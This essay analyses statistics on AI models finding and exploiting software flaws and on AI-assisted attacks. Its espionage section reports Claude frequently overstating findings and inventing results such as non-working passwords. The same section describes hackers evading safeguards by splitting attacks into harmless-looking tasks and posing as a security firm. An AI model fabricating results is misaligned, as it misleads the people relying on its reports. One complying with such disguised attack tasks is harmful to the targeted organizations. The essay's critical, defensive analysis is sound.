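Mythos Preview thus caused a crash at about 8.5% of the entry points and took full control at about 0.14%, or one in 700. Opus 4.6 never reached tier 5 in 7,000 runs, which implies, by the rule of three, a rate below about 0.04%. If Mythos Preview's true rate had been at that limit, it would have had only about a 1 in 900 chance of ten or more successes, assuming that the runs were independent. So the improvement is very unlikely to be luck, and it can't come from easier programs, because both models faced the same targets. Mythos Preview failed to take full control at 99.86% of the entry points, but it had only one attempt at each, and an attacker could make more.

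CyberGym, an academic benchmark of 1,507 known flaws in real open-source software, also has a complete denominator. A model gets a general description of each flaw and has to reproduce it. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's testing, Anthropic reported a score of 83% with one attempt at each task, compared with 67% for Opus 4.6. The tasks are easier than an open search because the model is told that a flaw exists and roughly what it is.

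Carlini and colleagues concentrated on memory errors partly because a computer can check them. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects when a running program accesses memory that it shouldn't. Anthropic sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 bugs that Opus 4.6 had found this way, and all of them were real. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate for such bugs below about 2.7%. This is the easy checking Heelan had in mind, but the result doesn't apply to flaws that no tool can confirm, such as a mistake in the rules for who may read a file.

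### Why 181 exploits were mostly two bugs

An attacker needs both a flaw and an exploit, which is a working method of using the flaw to do harm. According to the April post, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits for Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code on web pages, while Opus 4.6 had produced only two in several hundred attempts. The post does not give Mythos Preview's number of attempts alongside the 181.

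Anthropic's system card reports 250 trials, five from each of 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147. The other model's success rate was therefore 72.4%. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, a rate below 1%, so the gap between the models looks no smaller with denominators than it did in the raw counts.

The card also shows that the model had help. The crashes came with the task, so the model did not have to find the flaws. It attacked a test version of the JavaScript engine without the browser's sandbox, a barrier that stops a hijacked web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in Firefox 148. To succeed, the model had to read a secret and copy it to another folder, which requires powers that a web page shouldn't have.

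Almost every successful trial relied on the same two bugs. Anthropic prompted the model to start from a particular category of crash, but the model could look through all of them and kept choosing the two bugs that were easiest to exploit. When Anthropic repeated the test without those bugs, the rate of full success fell from 72.4% to 4.4%, according to hugobowne's *Section 3*, a summary that transcribes the values in the card's charts. The model still gained at least partial control in 85.2% of trials, about the same as before. Anthropic counted four different bugs that Mythos Preview could turn into a full exploit, while Opus 4.6 could do so with only one, and unreliably.

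The 250 trials were therefore far from 250 independent pieces of evidence about how many Firefox bugs the model can exploit. Once it has worked out how to exploit a bug, another trial with the same bug will probably succeed as well. Statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size. If n trials fall into equal groups of m, and ρ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the trials are worth about

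n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 250 trials split evenly between two bugs, m is 125. If ρ is 1, the trials are worth two independent observations. If it is 0.5 they are worth about four, and even at 0.1 they are worth only about 19.

The 72.4% is still the right number for some purposes. An attacker who had those crashes while people were still using Firefox 147 would have needed only one exploitable bug, so it wouldn't have mattered that other trials used the same one. The 4.4% is more useful for predicting how the model will do against next year's Firefox, since the next set of bugs may not include any as easy to exploit as those two. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better with the two bugs removed. After reading a few transcripts, Anthropic suspected that Sonnet had been wasting effort on those bugs without being able to exploit them.

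### The highlight reel and the replies to it

Ten days after the announcement, Schneier and David Lie objected in their essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only "a highlight reel of spectacular successes." They wanted to know how often the model had flagged sound code as vulnerable. Anthropic had reported that its security contractors gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. Schneier and Lie found this impressive but incomplete, because a model that also produces thousands of false alarms needs skilled people to sort through them. They also suspected that Mythos Preview would do worse on software unlike its training data, such as the software in medical devices and industrial controllers.

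This was fair about false alarms but less fair about failures in general, since the thousand OpenBSD runs and the 7,000 entry points are both denominators. Schneier went further in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), calling it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. The entry-point test is evidence against him, at least for the comparison with Anthropic's older models, although Anthropic designed and ran it.

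Other skeptics tried to show that the model was not special. AISLE, a company that sells its own AI system for finding flaws, gave small, cheap models the relevant code for the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models spotted a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that Anthropic had presented as a major discovery. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words). The OpenBSD flaw was much harder to find. One small model reconstructed it completely, while another described the code as "robust to such scenarios."

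The eight-out-of-eight result also needs a comparison, because a model that calls all code vulnerable would get the same score. Chase Brower, a reader, gave one of the small models the FreeBSD code with the flaw fixed, and it still reported a vulnerability. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions and added the results to AISLE's post. The models found the flaw in all 18 runs on the original code, but they also raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the fixed code.

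The likelihood ratio of a report from these models is therefore only 1.5. If one function in a thousand contains a serious flaw and the models behave the same way everywhere, scanning a thousand functions would produce one real alarm and about 666 false ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because a function that once had a flaw looks much more suspicious than ordinary code. But three of the six models raised the alarm every time, with or without the flaw, so their answers gave no information about whether this function was safe. The best model raised no false alarms in its three runs on the corrected code, but so few runs cannot exclude a false-alarm rate as high as 63%.

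Fort acknowledged that AISLE had not tested whether the small models could find the flaws in a full program by themselves. He concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system. As evidence of what these systems can do, he cited more than 180 confirmed CVEs in over 30 projects, but he again did not give the number of attempts.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested whether models could find the OpenBSD and FreeBSD flaws when given the entire file containing each one. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times on each file, for 80 runs in all. No run produced a fully correct account of either flaw, and only three identified the right function as the main finding. The models did much better when Semgrep supplied only the function that contained the flaw. On FreeBSD, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each explained an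 important part of the mechanism in all eight runs. With the whole file, GPT-5.4 had done so in two runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in none. Heelan had found the same pattern with o3, whose success rate fell from 8% to 1% when he gave it more code. So AISLE's experiment mostly shows that small models can recognize a flaw when someone else has already found the relevant code.

Semgrep's test can't show that the older models were unable to find the flaws. Eight failures in eight runs are compatible with a success rate of up to 31%. Even o3, with a success rate of 8%, would fail all eight runs about half the time. Anthropic ran its model on OpenBSD a thousand times and let it execute the program and test its guesses, while Semgrep used a simple prompt. Neither Semgrep nor AISLE tested Mythos Preview, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from the model and how much from the larger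 search.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Since May 2026, Anthropic has published a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. Its disclosure dashboard lists the totals below for November 2 (Anthropic, 2026). In these totals, "maintainers" are the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source project, and a "patch" is a correction to its code.

| Stage | Findings | Share of an earlier stage |
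|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Judged valid | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged valid |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| Reported in total | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
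| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

About 63% of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so the stages in the table don't form a single sequence. The firms had judged 6,009 findings valid, but only 1,862 of these had been sent to maintainers. The table also starts with candidates, so it leaves out runs in which the models found nothing. It can help estimate what share of candidates are real flaws, but not how often a search finds one.

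The 94.2% applies only to the findings that the firms reviewed. Anthropic did not choose these at random, because it prioritizes flaws that appear critical or high in severity. Nobody knows how many of the other 31,590 candidates are real. Partial identification gives a lower bound of 15.8% for overall precision if every unreviewed candidate is false, and an upper bound of 99.0% if every one is real. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about how precision differs between severe and minor findings. For example, if 60% of the unreviewed candidates were real, overall precision would be 66%. Reviewing a few hundred randomly chosen candidates would provide an estimate without that assumption.

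The unreviewed share is also growing. On October 8, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000, and said human capacity was the bottleneck. Less than a month later, Anthropic had almost 9,000 more candidates but only a few hundred more reviews.

Even within the reviewed group, Anthropic uses "valid" broadly, to include bugs that had already been reported and real bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix, for instance because an attacker could not normally reach the code. It acknowledges that the firms may make mistakes, and considers the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

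The low number of patches has made many people suspicious. Schneier wrote in June that the data seemed "fishy" because maintainers had fixed almost none of the flaws. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, made a similar complaint in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings (0.6%). But maintainers cannot fix flaws they haven't been told about, and Anthropic had reported only 5,087. The dashboard's 629 patches are 12.4% of those.

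VulnCheck's count of 217 comes from Anthropic's ledger, a list of individual findings on the same page as the dashboard, which gives 629. Anthropic reveals the details of a finding only when its disclosure window closes, which may explain part of the gap. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), by VulnCheck's researcher, reported an earlier gap in September, when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard claimed 421. It also identified three lists of advisories that did not agree. Garrity suspected that nobody was reviewing the ledger properly. *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), a German comparison of VulnCheck's review with Anthropic's dashboard, concluded that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a misreading. It also points out that the ledger omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own software and quietly fix.

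A real flaw can remain unpatched for many reasons. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, Anthropic attributed the missing patches to the recency of its reports, patches released without an announcement, and overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly. Recency is a weaker explanation now than it was in May. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,596 reports by the time the ledger opened in late May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those early reports, most of them would still have been open in November, unless many were duplicates that Anthropic later removed from its totals. Outside firms rejected 367 of the findings they reviewed, so false positives among those findings cannot account for the thousands of missing patches.

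Someone else had already patched some of the flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity counted 18 such cases in September. The earlier patches are evidence that the flaws were real, but they also mean that less of the improvement in security is due to the model.

The findings also include duplicates. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, of which VulnCheck counted 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. VulnCheck reported the duplicates as 4.4% of all 37,966 candidates, but most of those candidates have not reached the ledger. Duplicates make up 22.5% of the ledger's entries. If the other candidates contain duplicates at a similar rate, the 37,966 includes several thousand findings that are not separate flaws. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell between October and November because they no longer included duplicates and some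 withdrawn findings. Anyone who compared the two updates without reading the note could have thought that maintainers had stopped acknowledging reports.

The ledger includes a safeguard against selective reporting. Each entry contains a hash, a short code calculated from a file. It is practically impossible to work out the file from the hash or to produce a different file with the same hash. Anthropic can therefore keep the details of a flaw secret, and outsiders can later check that it did not change them. The hashes of withdrawn findings stay in the ledger, so the company cannot quietly remove an embarrassing one.

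Carlini and colleagues acknowledged the limits of this method. A hash proves that somebody had a certain file, but the file could be empty. The dates beside the hashes come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day it calculated or first listed the hash, so only an outsider who saved a copy of the page can confirm when an entry appeared. The ledger lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, so it leaves out about four fifths of the candidates and every run that found nothing.

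Counts of CVEs give an outside check on how many real flaws AI models have found. In April, VulnCheck found 40 CVEs that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Glasswing. By November, it had traced 442 to Anthropic, roughly 0.5% of all CVEs published in 2026. Many fixed flaws never receive a CVE, so this share is weak evidence of how many of the world's undiscovered flaws the models could find.

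### How severe the flaws are

In its announcements, Anthropic emphasized thousands of high- and critical-severity flaws, but severity ratings differ depending on who assigns them. In April contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases and were within one level in 98%. By May outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. In September Garrity compared the ratings for ledger entries that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

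Garrity concluded that Claude overestimates severity. It clearly did for the flaws he looked at, but reviewing only flaws that a model rated high would produce some of this gap even if its ratings were right on average. Suppose a model rates 100 flaws that are truly high in severity and 100 that are truly medium, and mislabels one in five of each group as the other. It will label 100 flaws as high, 20 of which are really medium. Reviewers who examine only those 100 will find 20 overestimates and no underestimates, because the 20 serious flaws that the model underrated were labeled medium.

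Maintainers and outside firms may also use different standards. A maintainer usually knows better than an outside firm whether an attacker could reach the faulty code in practice, but a project can change its own threshold, as curl's experience shows below. Garrity noted that the ledger omits the individual scores behind each severity rating, so readers cannot tell where the disagreements arise.

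In May, Anthropic projected that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 findings then rated high or critical would deserve that rating. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed the rating for 62.4%, and the projection assumes that the same rate holds for the other 4,450. Without that assumption, the number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* calculated a much lower "true positive rate" from the same update, about 17%, by dividing 3,900 by 23,019. It warned that users would have to sort through six findings for every one they fixed. But the 23,019 includes findings of every severity, while the 3,900 includes only those projected to be high or critical. The calculation therefore counts all 16,817 findings that the model rated medium or low as false positives, although most had not yet been assessed. About 17% of the candidates might turn out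 to be serious, if none of the lower-rated ones did, but 17% is wrong as an estimate of how many were real. The closest available figure for that is the 90.6% precision among assessed findings, with the limits already described.

The blog asked a better question about Anthropic's announcement that customers had used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. It asked how many vulnerabilities the model had found and what fraction of them the 2,100 represented. Anthropic's update doesn't give that total. It also doesn't give counts for each stage from finding to patching for the more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws that it credits to Anthropic and its Glasswing partners.

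### What curl's maintainers found

curl is a program for transferring data over the internet, with over 20 billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published his team's verdicts on two sets of findings from Anthropic's models. In Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, he described a Mythos scan of about 178,000 lines of code that he received in May. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, covered a report that arrived on November 5 from Anthropic's new scanning service for open-source projects.

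| Verdict of curl's maintainers | May | November |
|---|---|---|
| Findings labeled as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |
| Confirmed as vulnerabilities | 1 | 5 |
| Real bugs, but not vulnerabilities | 1 | 36 |
| Not bugs, or simply wrong | 3 | 4 |

The precision of the November report was 11% if a finding had to be a vulnerability and 91% if it only had to be a real bug. The higher figure is close to the 94.2% on Anthropic's dashboard, but a maintainer might doubt that number because of the lower one. Stenberg thought the reports were of high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low-severity, so they were not a sample of its most alarming ones. Stenberg's team had also raised its standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, which would have lowered the 11% even if the scanner had performed as well as before. Still,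 80% of these findings were "just a bug," compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports that curl received earlier in 2026.

The one November finding that was completely wrong would have been the most dangerous to accept, because its proposed fix replaced correct code with a version that contained the vulnerability the finding described.

After the May scan, Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. The scan found only one confirmed vulnerability, of low severity, and he saw no evidence that the model was much better than its predecessors. But curl was an unusually hard target. Other AI tools had already prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, including fixes for probably a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, so the easiest flaws had already been fixed. Stenberg acknowledged this and said the model might do much better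 on other code.

The result for Firefox was very different. By Anthropic's account, Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits other AI models too, and describes a sudden change from unwanted "slop" to very good bug reports. Mozilla's engineers had to fix the flaws, so they had little reason to accept imaginary ones. Firefox and curl differ in size, type and how thoroughly other tools had searched them, so a success rate from one is weak evidence about the other.

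Curl still had more than a few vulnerabilities left when Mythos found only one in May. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a single release in October would fix 22, one of them serious enough to bring the release forward. By November, the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. If all 22 were already in the code that Mythos scanned, it found at most one in 23 of the vulnerabilities there.

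## How common and how successful are AI-assisted attacks?

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack on a company. The attacker must also choose the target, get in, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and copy the data out. The best-known evidence that an AI model can do most of this work is a single case, described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, against roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's investigators believed the group was working for the Chinese state.

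The hackers built a framework that split each attack into small technical tasks and handed them to copies of Claude, so that each task looked harmless by itself. They also told Claude they worked for a legitimate security firm and were testing defenses. Most retellings of the case rely on three figures: about 30 targets, a small number of successes, and 80 to 90% of the work done by AI.

### Thirty targets and a handful of break-ins

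Anthropic's investigators confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. If a handful means four, the hackers succeeded against about 13% of their 30 targets. They chose those targets themselves, so the rate may not hold for other organizations. Even in a random sample, four successes in 30 would be compatible with a true rate of 4% to 31%. Anthropic mostly sees only what people do with Claude, so it may have missed break-ins that the group finished with other tools. Claude may also have tried dozens of ways into each target, in which case the success rate per attempt would be much lower.

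The report can't establish uplift, because only the hackers could say how often they would have broken into the same organizations without Claude.

The 80 to 90% figure is Anthropic's estimate of how much of the "tactical work" Claude did by itself, not a success rate. Investigators inferred it from the pace of activity, the number of requests and the pattern of use. They didn't define a unit of tactical work, and the result depends heavily on the unit. In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract a database and the human took five to 20 minutes. Claude's share of the time in these examples was between 86% and 99%. But according to Anthropic's public summary, people made all of the critical decisions, perhaps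 four to six per campaign, so Claude's share of those was zero. Neither calculation includes the time people spent building the framework.

Speed was an important part of the argument that Claude had worked autonomously. Anthropic originally reported "thousands of requests per second" in its public summary, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second. The corrected pace is still too fast for a person typing questions into a chatbot, but an ordinary script could match it, so it is weak evidence about how much judgment Claude exercised. Anthropic had better evidence in its logs, but it published only a summary.

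Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made things up. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic didn't report how many of Claude's claims were false, so nobody outside the company can calculate what fraction were true.

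The security researcher Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic's report had no indicators of compromise, which are the internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that help defenders recognize an intruder. Without them, other companies couldn't search their own networks for the group or check Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group doubted that attackers could make a model so compliant and reliable when legitimate users could not. Beaumont's objection is stronger. Anthropic had good reason to protect the victims' identities, but security companies routinely publish an attacker's addresses without naming the victims. Tentler's doubts are consistent with the report, since the group failed against most of its targets and Claude kept inventing results.

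If Anthropic interpreted its own logs correctly, the case shows that such attacks are possible. In 2025 a skilled group got a publicly available model to carry out most of the steps in several real intrusions, mainly with standard open-source tools. Anthropic went beyond this evidence when it wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models," because it had seen only one campaign and only its own model. It also concluded that less experienced groups could now potentially launch similar attacks. That may be true, but the group it observed was professional and well resourced.

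### What 832 banned accounts can show

Anthropic has since published a much larger sample. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarized what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that sorts attackers' techniques under 14 broad aims, or tactics. This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics.

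| What people used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Evading defenses, by any technique | 84.4% |
| Developing malware and other attack tools | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others inside a network | 6.5% |

Attackers in this sample mostly used Claude to prepare. 560 accounts used it to write malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement. Imperfect detection could explain some of this tenfold difference, but probably not all of it. Attackers might also have preferred other tools once they were inside a network, or they might never have got that far. Defenders can still learn from these counts which requests to look out for.

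The sample can't show how common AI-assisted attacks are. It includes only attackers who used Claude, were noticed and banned, and left enough detail for the researchers to identify their techniques. It leaves out attackers who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers. Guru and colleagues did not publish the total number of banned accounts or the number of people using Claude, so the 832 accounts in the sample can't be converted into a rate. Heavy users leave more detail behind, so the median of 16 techniques per account is probably higher than the median for all the accounts Anthropic banned.

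The study also cannot show how often the attacks worked. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the observed or potential impact. They added the points rather than multiplying them so that a zero on one component would not make the whole score zero. Someone who builds working malware but never uses it can therefore still score highly. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that the scores measure how worrying a case is and do not predict whether an attack will succeed.

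Their most striking result is that the share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. They listed growth in the number of attackers using AI as a key finding, but this result measures the mix of banned accounts, not their number. The mix can also change because Anthropic gets better at catching some attackers. Suppose that 500 low-risk and 500 riskier attackers use Claude in each half-year, and Anthropic always catches 40% of the low-risk ones. If it catches 20% of the riskier ones at first and 51% after improving its methods, their share of the banned accounts will rise from 33% to 56%, even though the attackers haven't changed.

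Guru and colleagues granted that better detection may have contributed to the trend. They also pointed to an increase in requests that made sense only if the attacker was already inside a network. This increase is some evidence of a real change, but better detection of such requests would have the same effect. Better detection could explain the whole trend only if Anthropic's chance of catching riskier attackers, relative to its chance of catching low-risk ones, rose about two and a half times. Outsiders can't rule that out without a record of how the detection methods changed.

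The sample also includes the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, which received the maximum score of 100. The group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attributed its high score to how it chained the techniques together, and the ATT&CK catalog has no category for chaining. So even a complete table of techniques would not have singled out the most dangerous account.

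Verizon included some of these results in its 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, a widely read annual study of security breaches. Numbers that appear in both places are therefore a single piece of evidence.

### How 80% of ransomware became "AI-driven"

Some statistics have a denominator but a questionable numerator. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management, stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks (2,272 of 2,811 recorded attacks, or 80.83%). In a ransomware attack, criminals lock a victim's files or threaten to publish them, and demand payment. MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025 after Beaumont and other security researchers ridiculed it.

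The researchers labeled eight criminal groups as users of AI and then counted all 2,272 attacks by those groups in 2024, without examining whether each attack involved AI. LockBit contributed 815, RansomHub 548 and Akira 314. This method would have counted all 815 LockBit attacks even if the group's only use of AI had been one member asking a chatbot to correct an email. The paper's wording is also stronger in the executive summary, where AI "drives" the attacks, than in the body, where they "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI."

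Even the labels had little support. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV and BlackBasta, the footnotes cite general overviews of the groups by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, the footnote cites a web page's prediction that the group was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025," the year after the attacks in question. FunkSec's label had the best support, since the security company Check Point had described the group as allegedly powered by AI. FunkSec accounted for 74 attacks, or 2.6% of the total.

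Beaumont objected that the paper offered no evidence that the major groups used AI, and that its claim didn't match what he saw when he monitored them. He also ridiculed it for treating Emotet, an old piece of malware, as an example of AI use. The paper makes the same mistake when it calls WannaCry and NotPetya AI-powered. Both are worms from 2017 that spread automatically by fixed rules, as worms had done for decades.

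The denominator is also weak. A later table in the paper lists attacks by ten "AI-associated" groups, and its 2024 column adds up to 2,811, the same number the paper gives as the total of all recorded ransomware attacks. Two of the ten groups, Play and Medusa, account for the 539 attacks that the paper did not attribute to AI users. So the 80.83% appears to mean that eight of ten selected groups carried out 81% of the ten groups' attacks. If the paper had counted all ten as AI users, as the table's heading suggests, the share would have been 100%.

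Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a company that sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them co-founded it. The paper urged executives to adopt AI-powered cyber risk management. This doesn't prove that anyone distorted the numbers to sell software, but the 80% figure was useful to the company, and the authors should have had someone without a stake in it check the count before publication.

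### Did AI help to rob Binance?

In a better study, researchers would examine each intrusion and judge whether AI played a material part. That is difficult because investigators can examine the victim's computers but not the attacker's conversations with a chatbot. AI companies can read the conversations but seldom learn what happened to the victim. Insurers and government agencies mostly hear about intrusions from the victims, so they are no better able to judge AI's role.

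The reported share of attacks that are AI-assisted could depend almost entirely on the counting method. Suppose AI materially helps in 30% of intrusions and leaves a recognizable trace in 10% of those. Investigators who count only cases where they can prove AI was used will report 3%. An analyst who counts every attack by a group that has ever used AI might report 80% for the same intrusions.

Sometimes even a detailed account of an attack doesn't show whether the attackers used AI. On October 29, 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributed the theft to North Korean hackers. Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026) summarizes Binance's account, which says the hackers spent months getting into its systems through fake job interviews, a tampered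 developer tool and compromised AI tools. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) described the AI tool as an internal one, so it belonged to Binance. *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* (Betz, 2026) also mentioned a compromised employee computer.

The theft counts as AI-assisted if an AI system only has to have been part of the attackers' route. It is less clear whether it counts if the attackers must have brought their own AI. Chatbots can help with sham job interviews, but North Korean hackers were using fake job offers years before capable chatbots existed. If AI must have carried out most of the attack, as Anthropic reported for the espionage campaign, a hijacked internal tool is not enough. The theft might also not meet the strictest test, that it would have failed without AI, because an intruder who already controls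 an employee's computer may well have other ways to reach the money.

The security executive Ori Segal argued in November, according to *The Jerusalem Post*, that only the internal AI tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. On that view, the theft is mainly evidence about the risk of giving AI tools access to valuable systems and shouldn't be used as evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. A total that combines both types of case is hard to interpret, and harder still if it also includes AI models that broke into real companies during tests, where no criminal was involved.

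Classifying the Binance theft as AI-assisted barely changes the count of AI-assisted attacks, because it is only one case, but it greatly changes the amount of money attributed to them. Suppose that all other cryptocurrency thefts in a year came to $3 billion and that none of them involved AI. The AI-assisted share of the money stolen would then be either zero or 68%, depending on how an analyst classified Binance.

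### More exploited flaws, but a smaller share

The most complete figures for 2026 track how many software flaws attackers have exploited, perhaps because exploitation is easier to observe, while intrusions are hard to sort. The denominator is the number of CVEs, the entries in the public catalog of flaws. The numerator comes from lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

Cornelißen (2026) reported in *100.000 CVEs* that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck had also recorded 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026 and described the share of CVEs that are exploited as stable at about 1.4%. One of its researchers attributed most of the flood of new CVEs to AI-assisted searches for flaws.

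Danger can grow even if the share of flaws that attackers are known to use stays the same. At 1.4%, attackers would be using about 670 of 48,150 flaws, but about 1,400 of 100,222. Defenders would then have about twice as many urgent flaws to fix.

The share has been stable only within 2026. It fell from 1.9% in the first half of 2025 to 1.4% in the first half of 2026, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck (2026) recorded 884 exploited flaws for 2025, so the 1,363 recorded by mid-November 2026 was a 54% increase with six weeks of the year left. The number of exploited flaws rose even though the share fell by about a quarter, because the total roughly doubled.

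Other organizations keep their own lists. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported a comparison by Talos, Cisco's security research unit, based on CISA's list. Greig (2026), in *Google*, covered a count by Google's threat researchers, and the security company Rapid7 has published figures for serious flaws only.

| Source | Period | Recorded flaws | Exploited flaws |
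|---|---|---|---|
| Garrity, for VulnCheck | First half of 2026 against the previous six months | Up 45% | Up 10%, to 495 |
| Hinton, citing Talos | October 2026 against a year earlier | Up 105% | Up 37% |
| Greig, citing Google | January to August 2026 | Monthly total doubled | 141, against 127 in all of 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Second quarter of 2026 against a year earlier | Doubled | Roughly steady, at 40 |

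The organizations report very different numbers of exploited flaws because they accept different evidence and include different flaws. But the three that give comparable growth rates, VulnCheck, Talos and Rapid7, all found that the number of exploited flaws had grown more slowly than the number of recorded flaws. At the rate of the first eight months, Google's count would reach about 210 by the end of the year, two thirds more than in 2025.

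The share is probably falling partly because AI tools are finding many flaws that attackers have little use for. Microsoft's security release in October contained 1,415 advisories, and attackers had exploited one of them. If defenders find thousands of minor flaws, the exploited share falls even when attackers are as active as before. The share is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the internet is. It is more useful to a team deciding what to fix first, since it means nearly all new flaws can wait.

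In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) calculated the ratio by dividing the number of flaws first seen in attacks during a period by the number published in that period. Many of the exploited flaws had been published earlier, so the ratio also isn't the chance that a newly recorded flaw will be exploited. Garrity also counted the flaws that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication, and found about 200 in the first half of 2026, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. The sharp rise in new flaws had therefore not yet led to more early attacks. Garrity warned that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so it was too soon to say whether attacks would rise too.

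He also found that attackers seemed to be getting faster. The median time between a flaw's publication and the first evidence of its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026. Some of that fall could be due to the sudden increase in new flaws, because exploited flaws will then tend to be younger even if attackers take as long as ever to exploit any given one.

Garrity then looked at 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall ratio. He concluded that flaws found with AI are no more likely to be exploited than others, and that the dangers of AI-assisted discovery had been overhyped. The first conclusion is reasonable for the flaws in his data, though many were so recent that attackers had had little time to exploit them. The second is not well supported, because the 1,061 flaws came from people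 who reported their findings and took credit for them. A flaw that a criminal found with AI and used in secret would not be counted among them, even if a defender later recorded the same flaw.

None of these lists shows how often attackers used AI to exploit a flaw. Google's researchers thought it possible that attackers were using AI to study patches and quickly turn them into attacks on anyone who had not yet updated. That would be dangerous, and it would raise the count of exploited flaws. But the count would also rise if monitoring improved or if ordinary criminals used a longer list of published flaws.

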